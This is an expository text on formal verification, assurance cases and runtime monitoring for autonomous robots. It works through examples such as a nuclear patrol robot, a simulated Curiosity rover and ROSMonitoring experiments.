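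RoboChart's tool can generate program code from the same diagram that engineers verify. This leaves less room for mismatches like the one found between the Dafny model and the prose description of Safe-ROS, but engineers then have to trust the generator. RoboChart is part of RoboStar, a wider framework that also covers the robot's surroundings. Ribeiro and co-authors write that engineers can use RoboStar to record assumptions about things such as floors, weather, the arrangement of obstacles and human behaviour.

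### PRISM and probabilities

Some requirements are about how often something happens. For example, an operator may accept that a patrol sometimes ends early but want to know how often. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can calculate this from a model that gives each step a probability. Abeywickrama and colleagues used it alongside RoboChart to study mission risks for the same robot.

Suppose a patrol has four legs and the robot completes each with probability 0.99. If a leg fails, the patrol ends. An engineer asks PRISM for the probability that the robot eventually completes the patrol:

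P=? [ F patrol_complete ]

The probability that the robot completes a patrol is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.961, so about one patrol in 25 fails. To complete 99% of its patrols, the robot would have to complete each leg with a probability of about 0.9975.

Nobody needs a model checker for that multiplication, but small additions soon make the arithmetic harder. Suppose that after half of the failures the robot can back up and try the same leg again. Let x be the probability that it eventually completes a leg. It either succeeds at once, or fails, recovers and faces the same chance x again:

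x = 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 × x, so x = 0.99/0.995 ≈ 0.995

The probability of completing all four legs rises to about 0.980. A model that includes batteries, several speeds and changing radiation levels may contain thousands of such equations, which PRISM solves together. PRISM can also calculate averages, such as the expected energy used on a patrol.

These results are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. Engineers would need about 300 successful legs in a row to claim with 95% confidence that a leg fails less than once in 100 attempts, by the rule for failure-free tests. The multiplication also assumes that legs fail independently. If a wet floor causes most failures, the robot will tend either to complete the whole patrol or to struggle on every leg, and the 0.961 figure will be wrong.

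### Joining results with assumptions and guarantees

No single tool handles lidar data, route planning, agents and messages equally well, so engineers often verify the parts of a robot separately. They then need a reason to believe that the results fit together. In Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, each part has an assumption A about its input and a guarantee G about its output. The basic claim for each part is:

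A(input) ⇒ ◇ G(output)

If a component's input meets its assumption, its output eventually meets its guarantee. One example is a planetary rover with a planner that proposes routes and an agent that selects one. The agent's assumption is that every proposed route contains the goal. Its guarantee is that it selects one of the proposed routes and that no other proposed route is shorter.

To join the two, engineers show that the planner's guarantee implies the agent's assumption. The argument then runs as follows, provided each line holds at every moment:

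1. If the planner's assumption holds, its guarantee eventually holds.
2. If the planner's guarantee holds, the agent's assumption holds.
3. If the agent's assumption holds, its guarantee eventually holds.
4. Therefore, if the planner's assumption holds, the agent eventually selects a shortest route to the goal.

The engineers can verify the planner with one tool and the agent with another, or test a part whose code they cannot see. They can also replace the planner without repeating the agent's proof if the new planner meets the same guarantee.

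Writing the assumptions down can expose a mistake before anyone runs a tool. Suppose a landslip blocks every route and the planner returns an empty list. The agent's assumption still holds, because an empty list contains no route that misses the goal. But the agent cannot select a route from an empty list, so no program could meet the guarantee. The example must also assume that the planner has found at least one route, and the rover needs a rule for when there is none.

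Components that depend on each other in a loop are harder to verify. A planner may rely on an accurate position estimate, while the estimate is accurate only if the planner avoids dust clouds. If each guarantee depends only on the other, the argument is circular and both could fail together. Engineers can often break the circle by reasoning forward in time. They show that the estimate is accurate at the start, that an accurate estimate leads to a good plan for the next step, and that a good plan keeps the next estimate accurate. In 2019 Farrell and colleagues were still developing rules for loops and branches. The RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for nuclear sites, later reported a contract language for ROS and a tool called Vanda to support this kind of verification.

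The 2019 paper also proposes a confidence score, which counts how many of three kinds of technique (testing, simulation-based testing and formal methods) suit each of the rover's four parts. The total is nine out of a possible 12, or 75%. The score sensibly favours variety, but it does not measure the probability that the rover works, and it counts a careless test the same as a thorough one.

### A simulated Curiosity rover

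In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) show how much can be proved by verifying parts of a system separately, and where the links between those proofs are missing. They took a ROS simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover and added a Gwendolen agent to make decisions that people on Earth would normally make. The rover patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It must skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high, and must not open its arm or camera mast in strong wind. The simulation assumes that the battery never runs out.

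| Part | Method | Example of a verified property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AJPF | If the agent orders a move to A, it eventually believes that it is at A |
| Link between agent and surroundings | Dafny | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | CSP and FDR | If a program sends a task, it eventually receives a result |

The Dafny model also includes a proof that the rover is never at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high. The team wrote runtime monitors to check some of the model's assumptions during simulated runs, such as the assumption that wind speed is never negative.

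The agent result and the CSP result in the table do not yet support each other. The agent will believe that it is at A only if it receives news of its arrival, but the CSP property guarantees only that some result always comes back, and in ROS that can be a report that the task failed. A message that the wheels are stuck would satisfy the property without giving the agent any reason to believe that it had arrived. To join the two results, engineers would need a stronger guarantee about the wheels or a weaker claim about the agent. Cardoso and colleagues leave such links to future work, so their study supports claims about several parts of the rover but not yet an overall claim about its mission.

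### A tunnel inspection robot

*Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers* (Rafiq, Bishop and Watson, 2026) describes a more recent project that includes a combined check. The project's robot, ST_AIR, inspects underground tunnels. Rafiq, Bishop and Watson modelled 29 behaviours, which they derived from the mission and from hazards such as gas, incoming water, unstable slopes, corrosion and poor visibility.

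The team first verified the mission software and the safety supervisor separately, then connected the two models and verified that they work together correctly. The combined check matters because two correct programs can still block each other. For example, the supervisor might pause the robot until the mission software confirms that it has saved its data, while the mission software waits for the robot to reach the next waypoint before saving. Each would behave as designed, but the robot would stay in the tunnel indefinitely because of a deadlock like the Remote Agent's.

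Checking the combined model directly avoids having to find the right assumptions and guarantees, but the number of states can grow quickly. If the mission model and the supervisor have 1,000 states each, the combination may have up to a million. A modern model checker can still handle that, but not if several more programs of the same size are added. The ST_AIR results apply to design models, so the team would need further evidence that the robot's code and sensors match them.

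### What researchers use, and what holds them back

Safe-ROS is typical in its reliance on model checking. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, searched for research published from 2007 to 2024. They began with 20,764 search results and ended with 181 relevant papers. A paper could count towards more than one of these approaches:

| Approach | Papers |
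|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Automatic construction of plans that meet a formal requirement | 17 |
| Automatic construction of controllers that meet one | 15 |
| Formal specification alone | 6 |
| A combination of formal methods | 31 |

Most researchers described the robot as a system of states and transitions (117 papers), and half wrote the required properties in temporal logic (90 papers). Others used a probabilistic temporal logic, the kind that PRISM checks (21 papers).

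*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018), an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, allows a rough comparison. It covered research up to 2018 on machines ranging from football robots to pilotless aircraft, and model checking was the most common method there too. The share of papers that combined formal methods rose from 13% in the earlier survey to 17% in the later one. Azaiez and colleagues also found a marked increase in runtime verification after 2013 and more theorem proving in recent years.

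The comparison is rough, because the later survey searched more widely and used different search terms. Those terms included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which would have favoured papers on those methods. The team also did not search the Springer and Elsevier databases directly. The counts measure published research, so they don't show how many working robots have verified software.

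Both surveys also discuss what makes verification difficult. Luckcuck and colleagues separate the difficulties caused by a robot's surroundings from those caused by its internal organisation. Azaiez and colleagues point to the mixture of software logic and continuous movement, which makes models very large. A model that recorded the patrol robot's position to the nearest centimetre on a floor 10 metres square would have a million positions. Adding 360 directions and 100 speeds would give it 36 billion states, even without any obstacles. The Safe-ROS team therefore reduced the whole lidar scan to one belief, and much then depends on whether that belief is right.

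Changing surroundings are another obstacle, since engineers cannot foresee everything a robot may meet. The last obstacle listed is regulatory, since even a trustworthy verification result may not meet a regulator's expectations.

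## How does a proof become evidence in an assurance case?

An assurance case must connect a model checker's report to the claim that the robot will not hit anything, and most of the claims in between need evidence other than proofs.

### A worked argument for the patrol robot

The following hypothetical argument extends the GSN fragment whose top goal, G1, is that the patrol robot does not collide with anything in Store A.

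Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 m/s and its lidar scans ten times a second. The stop program has to order a halt within 0.05 seconds of receiving a scan with a reading below 20 cm, and engineers have proved that a timed model of the program always does so. In the worst case, an obstacle is just over 20 cm away at one scan. The robot then covers 5 cm before the next scan, 2.5 cm while the program reacts, 2.5 cm while the order reaches the motors and 6 cm while braking:

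5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 6 = 16 cm

The robot stops 4 cm from the obstacle. The proof accounts for only one of the four distances, so the argument needs several other claims.

| Goal | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The stop program orders a halt within 0.05 seconds of receiving a scan with a reading below 20 cm | Model-checking results |
| G3 | The requirement is right: a halt ordered under these conditions leaves enough room to stop | Hazard analysis, the distance calculation and a second engineer's review |
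| G4 | The program on the robot behaves like the verified model | Code generated from the model, or tests that compare the two |
| G5 | The lidar detects every obstacle in the robot's path | Trials with drums, pipes and cables |
| G6 | The robot comes to rest within 8.5 cm of the halt order | Braking trials with worn tyres and on a wet floor |
| G7 | The model checker gives correct answers | The tool's record, or a second tool that repeats the check |

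In the diagram, G2, G3, G5 and G6 are below the strategy S1 and must together support G1. G4 and G7 are below G2, next to the model-checking results, because those results are weak evidence about the real program unless both claims are true. If the model checker has a fault, G2 loses its support but may still be true.

G3 is easy to neglect because a program can provably meet a bad requirement. The patrol robot's earlier stopping rule had a half-second limit, which let the robot travel 25 cm before the program ordered a halt. Engineers could prove that the program met that limit, and the robot would still run into the drum.

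Engineers can sometimes prove G4 as well, but no proof can show that a mathematical description of the lidar, floor and brakes matches the real ones. The University of York's *CyPhyAssure Project*, which developed tools for robot assurance cases, treats any argument for such a match as inherently informal.

Someone also has to check that G1 follows from the goals beneath it. Here it does not, because a robot that turns on the spot can swing a rear corner into a drum beside it, and the braking calculation covers only forward driving. The author could add a goal about turning or forbid turns near the drums.

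A reviewer can estimate how much each claim contributes to the remaining doubt. Suppose she thinks G2 has a 2% chance of being false, G3 1%, G5 5% and G6 2%. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum, 10%, whether or not the claims are independent, so she can be at least 90% confident that all four are true. A flawless proof of the real program would remove the 2% for G2 and raise this minimum to 92%. Lidar trials that halved the doubt about G5 would raise it to 92.5%, so in this example the trials would be slightly more useful than a better proof.

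### The inspection rover

*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) presents a much larger argument for the inspection rover that searches a grid for unusually hot places. The researchers, from NASA's Ames Research Center and universities in Britain and Ireland, invented the rover for the study and did not implement all of it, so their safety case is interim.

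Bourbouh and colleagues used each tool for a separate job and used the assurance case to explain how the results fit together. Many other projects that combine formal methods translate one tool's language into another's.

| Tool | Job in the study |
|---|---|
| AdvoCATE, NASA's editor for assurance cases | Recording hazards and safeguards, and building the GSN argument |
| FRET | Turning 28 requirements into temporal logic |
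| CoCoSim, with the model checker Kind2 | Checking whether the contracts of the rover's parts together imply a requirement on the whole rover |
| Kind2 alone | Checking the program that chooses the next destination |
| Event-B, a method based on set theory and proof | Verifying the route planner |

The safety expert began with a hazard analysis and found 25 hazards. The top two were losing the rover and ending the inspection before the rover had visited every hot place. The team derived three requirements for the whole rover from these two, with mixed results.

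| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| R1: The rover does not run out of battery | Verified in under 20 seconds |
| R2: The rover does not collide with an obstacle | Not verified for the whole rover |
| R3: The rover visits every hot place it can reach | Verified in minutes on a 3 × 3 grid and in hours on a 4 × 4 grid; checks on larger grids did not finish, even after several days |

Bourbouh and colleagues say that the failure with R2 occurred because they had no CoCoSim model of the vision system and because the specification was too complex. A faster computer or a simpler specification might help with the complexity, but verification would still require a model of the vision system.

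They did prove part of R2 in Event-B:

∀p, x · p ∈ PlanSet ∧ x ∈ p ⇒ x ∉ Obs

The proof shows that no route the planner proposes passes through a location in Obs, the set of known obstacles. Because it is about a planner in general, it avoids the explosion of states that stopped Kind2 on larger grids. It has a similar role in the argument to G2. The rover can still collide with an obstacle if the vision system leaves that obstacle out of Obs, or if the rover's software has the wrong position for it. Bourbouh and colleagues write that everything depends on the accuracy of the rover's position, which they could not verify formally and which engineers would have to test physically.

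The work also changed the rover's design. After the hazard analysis, the team added a component that checks the map for contradictions, such as an obstacle on top of the charging station. They also had the rover plan a route from each destination to the charger, so that it could check in advance whether it had enough battery to reach the destination and then the charger. Other changes made verification easier. The team replaced pairs of coordinates with single numbers and made the remaining battery charge an output that the model checker could access. CoCoSim needed an update before it could handle unimplemented components.

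AdvoCATE generated the skeleton of the argument from the hazards, requirements and results, and the team extended it. Under the claim that CoCoSim had verified R1, they placed four further claims:

- The formal version of R1 means the same as the English one.
- CoCoSim's results are trustworthy.
- The descriptions of the rover in the different tools agree.
- The result for R1 is valid, given what it assumes about the other components.

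This exposed work that a list of successful proofs would have left out. The team had to check by hand whether the AdvoCATE, Simulink, Kind2 and Event-B descriptions matched, and had to justify CoCoSim's translation of Simulink diagrams into Kind2's input language. They found that combining the results took intensive cooperation between the safety and verification experts, and they admit doing much of it ad hoc.

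One of their requirements shows why the first of the four claims needs a human reviewer. In English, the rover has to select the charging station as its next destination whenever the recharge flag is set to true. The formula FRET produced applies only at the moment the flag changes from false to true. A program could satisfy the formula by selecting the charger at that moment, even if it switched to a hot place one step later with the flag still true. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the requirement's writer meant.

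### Regenerating the argument after a change

An assurance argument can go out of date when the software changes. If a programmer changes the stop program on Tuesday, the diagram may still cite a proof of Monday's version. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a review by Cârlan and colleagues, which found that engineers update safety cases mostly by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors.

In November 2025, they published their own answer, a framework for the nuclear inspection robot with the Patrol, Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes. It has three phases, covering design, operation and later changes, but they carried out only the design phase. Using RoboChart and the model checker FDR, they showed that a 209-state model of the safety controller is deterministic and free of deadlock. They also wrote PRISM2GSN, a program that runs PRISM whenever an engineer saves the file of properties.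 It then writes a new GSN argument with one goal for each property and attaches PRISM's result as the solution. Engineers still have to link the RoboChart results by hand.

The trigger may miss changes to the model. As Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the program, it monitors the property file. If an engineer changed only the model, for example by raising the chance that the robot strays into a forbidden zone, the argument would not change until someone saved the property file again.

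Automatic updating also does nothing to correct a badly written property. Abeywickrama and colleagues intend one of their properties to guarantee that critical radiation always puts the robot into Emergency Retrieval:

P≥1 [ F (rad = 2 & sw = 2) ]

Here rad = 2 means that the latest reading is critical, and sw = 2 means that the robot is in Emergency Retrieval. As printed, the formula requires that, with probability 1, a patrol eventually reaches a moment when both are true. But the robot in the printed model takes at most four new readings, each with a 2% chance of being critical, so fewer than one patrol in 12 has any critical reading. The formula is false however well the safety controller works. This version is closer to the stated intention:

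P≥1 [ G (rad = 2 ⇒ F sw = 2) ]

It would also fail in the printed model, but for a more useful reason. Nothing makes the robot wait for the safety controller to react. After a critical reading, the robot can drive on, record a safe level at the next waypoint and stay in Patrol. PRISM2GSN would copy the result for either formula into the argument, so a person would have to check which one expressed the requirement.

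The other two phases are proposals. During operation, monitors would reopen a goal if the robot violated one of the goal's assumptions or confidence in the goal fell below a set level. After a software update, a tool would sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would plan new checks according to cost and importance to safety. For now, engineers add the labels these phases would need to the diagram by hand, and the monitors are future work.

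*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that automates more of the steps from requirement to evidence. An engineer enters each requirement in a template with fixed wording. Software then writes the formal property, passes it to FDR, PRISM or the proof assistant Isabelle, and replaces the old evidence in the assurance case with the new result. If a check fails, the case records the failure in place of any earlier success, but the engineer has to look in the verification tool for the counterexample.

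They built this system and tried it on designs for four robots, with 12 formal properties in total. One robot delivers mail, one paints with high voltage, one works under water and one unscrews laptop screens. The system took less than 0.7 seconds for each robot to write the properties and insert the evidence, not counting verification.

Yan and colleagues estimate that filling in a template takes five to ten minutes per requirement. The template saves three to ten minutes of writing a formal property and one or two minutes of updating the case. An expert therefore roughly breaks even the first time and saves time when the design changes, because the computer repeats the work. These estimates come from the team's own experience with small designs.

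The mail robot also shows that an argument can be complete in form but weak in substance. Its top requirement is to deliver the mail, and one threat is a flat battery. PRISM verified that the probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each of eight offices. However, a robot that went flat at each office on 12% of its runs would meet this requirement and fail on 96% of its runs overall. The other two verified requirements are that the robot makes more than eight moves on average before its battery runs out and that at least one possible run avoids getting stuck. All three could hold for a robot that seldom completed a day's deliveries. The software correctly attached every result to its claim, but it did not check whether the claims together established the top requirement.

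### Machine-checked cases in Isabelle

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write mathematical proofs and checks every step. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) uses it to hold an entire assurance case, including ordinary English text. SACM, a standard format for assurance cases, can represent GSN and similar notations.

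In this system, each reference in the argument points to an item such as a theorem or a test report, and Isabelle checks that the item exists and is of the right kind. Isabelle also reports when a changed definition breaks a proof. These checks cannot show that the English claims are true or that the evidence is strong enough. Foster and colleagues state that assurance cases "can never be fully formalised", because people have to validate the models by informal means.

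Foster and colleagues' main example is Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room by checking a card and a fingerprint. It is not a robot, but its developers published an unusually complete set of documents. The Isabelle model has 60 state variables and 38 main operations. Foster and colleagues proved three security properties for which the original documents had offered only partly formal arguments. In doing so, they found that the original specification lacked a few conditions the proofs needed. This benefit came from formalising the specification rather than the argument.

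*Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots* (Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi, 2019) uses the same system for a mobile robot. It starts with an almost empty assurance case and extends it twice.

| Version | Contents of the model | Safety guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A single fact, "harm", and a movement that changes nothing | The robot causes no harm | None about the surroundings |
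| Second | Locations, some of them occupied | The robot is never at an occupied location | Nothing enters the next location while the robot is moving there |
| Third | Planned routes and emergency braking | The robot does not drive into an occupied location | Nothing appears within the minimum braking distance |

Gleirscher and colleagues accept that the proof for the first version is correct but worthless, because the model contains nothing that could do harm. In the second version, they defined "harm" as "the robot's location is occupied". They then proved that every step of the more detailed robot matches a step the simpler one could take. A general theorem carries the old safety guarantee over to the new model, so engineers do not have to start again each time they add detail.

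The theorem does not carry over guarantees of progress. Adding detail can remove some of the robot's possible behaviours, which never makes it less safe in this sense but may leave it unable to reach its goal, so engineers have to prove progress again for each version. Gleirscher and colleagues also leave open whether the model fits a real robot. In the third version, safety depends largely on the assumption that nothing appears within the braking distance, which someone would have to justify from the site's layout and traffic.

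Foster, Nemouchi and O'Halloran applied the system to an autonomous underwater vehicle in *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (2020), and encoded the SI system of physical units in Isabelle. Checking units can expose a formula that adds a speed to a distance, but would not reveal that a programmer had declared the wrong unit for the lidar. *ACCESS* (2024), which describes a method for developing a whole system around its assurance case, also uses an underwater vehicle as its example. Because of confidentiality and complexity, it presents only the activities that benefit from automation, so outside readers cannot judge the complete argument.

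### Reusing an argument

Operators of similar robots will need similar arguments, and a reference assurance case could save each of them from writing one from scratch. Yan and colleagues discuss templates by Wassyng and colleagues that specify the claims, strategies and kinds of evidence for a complete case covering a line of products. A manufacturer then fills in the template for each product. Yan and colleagues' own pattern covers only the link between one verification claim and its evidence, so an engineer could use it many times within a larger template.

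Some parts of an argument are easier to reuse than others. If a second nuclear site bought the same patrol robot with identical software, it could reuse the model-checking results and the claims about the code and the tool (G2, G4 and G7). It would have to repeat the lidar and braking trials (G5 and G6) if its floor or drums were different. For claims such as G7, Sljivo and colleagues have written reusable patterns that record a verification tool's assumptions and when its results apply.

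A template can also remind an author of claims that are easy to forget, such as the claim that the requirement is right. But an author in a hurry may copy the template's assumptions as well. "Nobody enters during a patrol" may be true in Store A, where the door stays locked, but false in a store that people use as a short cut.

### From a proof to a failure rate

Reviewers often want a numerical estimate of reliability, which a proof alone does not provide. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to obtain one for a system with two channels, each of which can make the system safe by itself. Channel A is complex and certain to contain faults, while channel B is simple enough that it may contain none.

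For the patrol robot, channel A could be the navigation software, which steers around obstacles, and channel B the stop program. Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the robot meets an obstacle. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could ever make it fail. The robot hits the obstacle only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect:

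P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the probability of a collision is at most 0.00001 per encounter. By the rule for failure-free tests, demonstrating that bound directly at 95% confidence would take 300,000 encounters, while demonstrating p_A alone would take 3,000.

This multiplication does not assume that the two programs fail independently, because whether B is perfect depends on how its programmers wrote it, not on which obstacle the robot meets. The bound is also cautious, because it allows for an imperfect B that fails every time A does.

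A formal proof is evidence for a low p_B, but p_B must also allow for faults in the requirement, the code and the tool. In the worked argument, the reviewer had 2% doubt about G2, which covers the code and the tool, and 1% about the requirement. Together these put p_B at up to 0.03, which raises the bound to 0.00003. Both percentages are judgements. Measuring p_B would require data on how often verified programs later turn out to have faults, which nobody was collecting when Littlewood and Strigini looked in 2011.

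An assessor does not know p_A and p_B exactly, and the same mistake could raise both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both teams worked from a poor hazard analysis. If they did, p_A is 0.0091 and p_B is 0.091. Otherwise, they are 0.0001 and 0.001. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is about 0.00008, eight times the 0.00001 obtained by multiplying the averages. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask the assessor to add an allowance for doubts that affect both channels.

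A shared sensor invalidates the bound more directly. If both channels use the same lidar and it misses one drum in 1,000, both fail at that drum, even if the stop program is perfect. The probability of a collision is then at least 0.001, a hundred times the calculated limit. The bound therefore does not apply to the Safe-ROS prototype, whose channels share a lidar. Giving the stop program its own sensor would help, but any sensor can break, so the engineers would have to add its failure rate to the result, along with that of the brakes, which both channels need.

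The bound covers only failures to stop. A stop program that halted the robot all the time would be perfect by this measure, so engineers have to count needless stops separately.

### Do assurance cases encourage wishful thinking?

An assurance case starts from the claim that the system is safe, and its author then looks for support. Critics argue that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes.

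Their best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the work was signed off as complete. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier for the people who run the equipment to understand.

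Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, goes further and argues that engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis, because people who set out to prove it safe will probably succeed. She also points to the lack of good evidence that regulation based on safety cases reduces accidents. The Nimrod is only one case, and Haddon-Cave found incompetence and complacency that could have undermined any method. Even so, the bias Leveson describes is plausible, and a formal proof could make it worse if an impressive theorem distracted reviewers from the lidar.

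In *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?*, Graydon (2015) questions attempts to formalise the argument itself. He surveyed the proposals and found no convincing evidence that formalisation improves arguments enough to justify the effort. It may even do harm, since fewer people can read formal logic than English, and an argument benefits from many critical readers. The examples above partly support him. A logic checker would not detect that the mail robot could run out of charge on most runs, or that the patrol robot's rear corner swings out when it turns, unless someone had put the relevant facts into the model. Isabelle's checks for missing and outdated evidence are more clearly useful, but Foster and colleagues do not measure how many errors these checks prevent.

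Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) respond to both kinds of criticism in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter assurance cases. They want authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the patrol robot, one defeater of G5 might be that the lidar cannot see glossy black drums. The author has to refute it with evidence, change the robot or the argument, or openly accept the remaining doubt. The defeater stays on record, so a later reviewer can see what the author considered. A reviewer can also build a counter-argument that the robot is unsafe, which is close to what Leveson recommends.

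They also ask how strongly an item of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One way to express this is a ratio:

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

If the "if" part of a property can never be true, a successful check of that property has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Passing a braking trial has a ratio of nearly 10 if a robot with good brakes almost always passes and a robot with bad brakes fails nine times out of ten.

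Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position on formalisation. They argue that each step of the argument should be logically valid, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims beneath it are. Where a step is not valid, the author has to add a side claim, such as the missing goal about turning. The claims can stay in English, and people judge whether they are true. This keeps the argument readable and limits formal checking to its structure, but it does not fully meet Graydon's objection, because Bloomfield and Rushby support their proposal with reasons and examples, not measurements.

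Graydon suggested settling the question by experiment. Researchers could plant errors in an assurance case, give one group of reviewers a plain GSN version and another group a version with recorded defeaters or formal logic, and count how many errors each finds.

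## What does monitoring the running robot add?

An assurance case depends on claims that engineers make about the robot and its site before the robot starts work. A runtime monitor can check some of these claims on every patrol. It observes the physical robot and needs no model of the rest of the software, but it can report a problem only after the problem has begun.

### From a formula to a verdict

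A monitor reads the sequence of events so far and gives one of three verdicts. As defined in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), "satisfied" means the property will hold however the run continues, "violated" means it will fail however the run continues, and "not yet known" covers all other cases.

Engineers usually generate the monitor from the formula. A tool builds one machine that tracks whether the run could still satisfy the formula, and another that tracks whether it could still violate it. The verdict is "violated" once the run can no longer satisfy the formula, and "satisfied" once it can no longer violate it. The tool then merges the two machines into one that takes a single step per event. In the worst case, the size of the merged machine is doubly exponential in the formula's length, according to *A Note on Runtime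 Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025).

The patrol robot's stopping rule needs only a small machine. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, "stopped within half a second" becomes:

□ (too_close → ◇[0,5] stopped)

The brackets allow at most five more readings before the robot stops. Seven states are enough to monitor this: one for when no stop is due, five to count the readings since the warning, and one for "violated". In the following run, the robot stops 0.1 seconds late.

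| Time (s) | Too close | Stopped | Verdict on "stopped within 0.5 seconds" | Verdict on "eventually stopped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | No | No | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 0.1 | Yes | No | Not yet known (stop due by 0.6) | Not yet known |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Yes | No | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 0.6 | Yes | No | Violated | Not yet known |
| 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Violated | Not yet known |

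The rule without a deadline can never fail on a finite run. It can't receive "satisfied" either, because after one stop the robot might approach another drum and keep moving. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must reach and leave its destination infinitely often. The rule with the deadline can fail, but it can't receive "satisfied" while the robot is running, because the robot may break it later. A rule that applies for a limited time, such as "the robot returns to its charger within 30 minutes", can receive either final verdict.

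*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes monitors that divide "not yet known" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the rule without a deadline, such a monitor would report "presumably false" from 0.1 seconds until the robot stopped. It would still report this after a minute if the robot was still moving, so the operator could not tell a normal stop from a failed one.

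Requirements should therefore include deadlines, even if the engineers' model checker cannot handle them. Each deadline must also leave time to act if it is missed. The monitor in the table reports the failure half a second after the warning, when the robot has already hit the drum. A monitor meant to prevent the collision has to check an earlier step, such as whether the stop program ordered a halt within 0.05 seconds.

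The monitor must also be able to observe the events in the requirement. The Safe-ROS agent adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it orders a stop, so a monitor should instead use the wheel sensors to detect whether the robot has stopped.

### Logging, warning and taking control

According to Space ROS's *Ogma*, the guide to a NASA tool that generates monitors, users have to decide for themselves how to respond to a violation. The patrol robot's designers could choose among these responses:

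| Response | Example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Record that a halt order came late | Someone reads a needless entry |
| Warn | Tell the operator that stopping distances are growing | Someone checks good brakes, and may ignore the next warning |
| Take control | Stop the robot | The patrol ends early, and someone may have to fetch the robot |

Warning an operator works for slow changes such as brake wear, but it is too slow for obstacles, because the robot would travel a metre if the operator took two seconds to react. A warning may also not identify the cause of the problem, and Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues argue in *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* that recovery depends on finding it. For example, a robot could stop late because its program is slow or because the floor is wet, and restarting the program would help only if the program were the cause.

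ROSMonitoring, a tool for robots that use ROS, reroutes chosen messages through a monitor, which passes them to a separate program, the oracle, that evaluates the property. The monitor can either log the messages for later analysis or filter them, holding each one until the oracle returns a verdict.

Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, used ROSMonitoring for logging. ARIAC is a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which entrants program a simulated factory robot to collect parts. In 2020 a robot that hit a person could still get the highest score. The team added a monitor for the distance between the gantry robot, which moves on overhead rails, and a human operator. They used the separation formula from the machine-safety rules with a reaction time of 1.0 second, a stopping time of 1.5 seconds and an allowance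 of 2.6 m:

distance ≥ 2.5 × (person's speed) + 1.0 × (robot's speed) + 2.6

For a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s, the minimum distance between them is 7.6 m. An extra program published their positions and speeds 100 times a second, so the monitor did not need the entrants' source code. When a sample controller was about to drive the robot into a person, the monitor detected the violation and logged an error.

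This is a proof of concept with one reported detection and no figures for missed violations or false alarms. The simulator supplied the positions and speeds directly, whereas a factory would have to measure them with sensors. The team also set the robot's braking distance to zero in the formula, although a robot that brakes evenly from 1 m/s over 1.5 seconds travels 0.75 m. The 2.6 m allowance might cover this, but it also makes the monitor report a violation whenever someone stands within 2.6 m of a stationary robot.

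Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended the tool to long-running tasks, which ROS 2 calls actions. When the new version blocks a request, such as a drive to a waypoint, it sends a refusal so that the requesting program isn't left waiting for an answer. If the robot has already accepted the task, the monitor has to cancel it, because hiding the task's progress messages would not stop the robot.

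The test used a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. The monitor's rules allow a drive to start only when the arm is in its folded or carrying position, and forbid starting an arm movement or opening the gripper during a drive. Without the monitor, the robot obeyed a command to open its gripper two metres into a drive and dropped the box it was carrying. With the monitor, it kept hold of the box and drove on.

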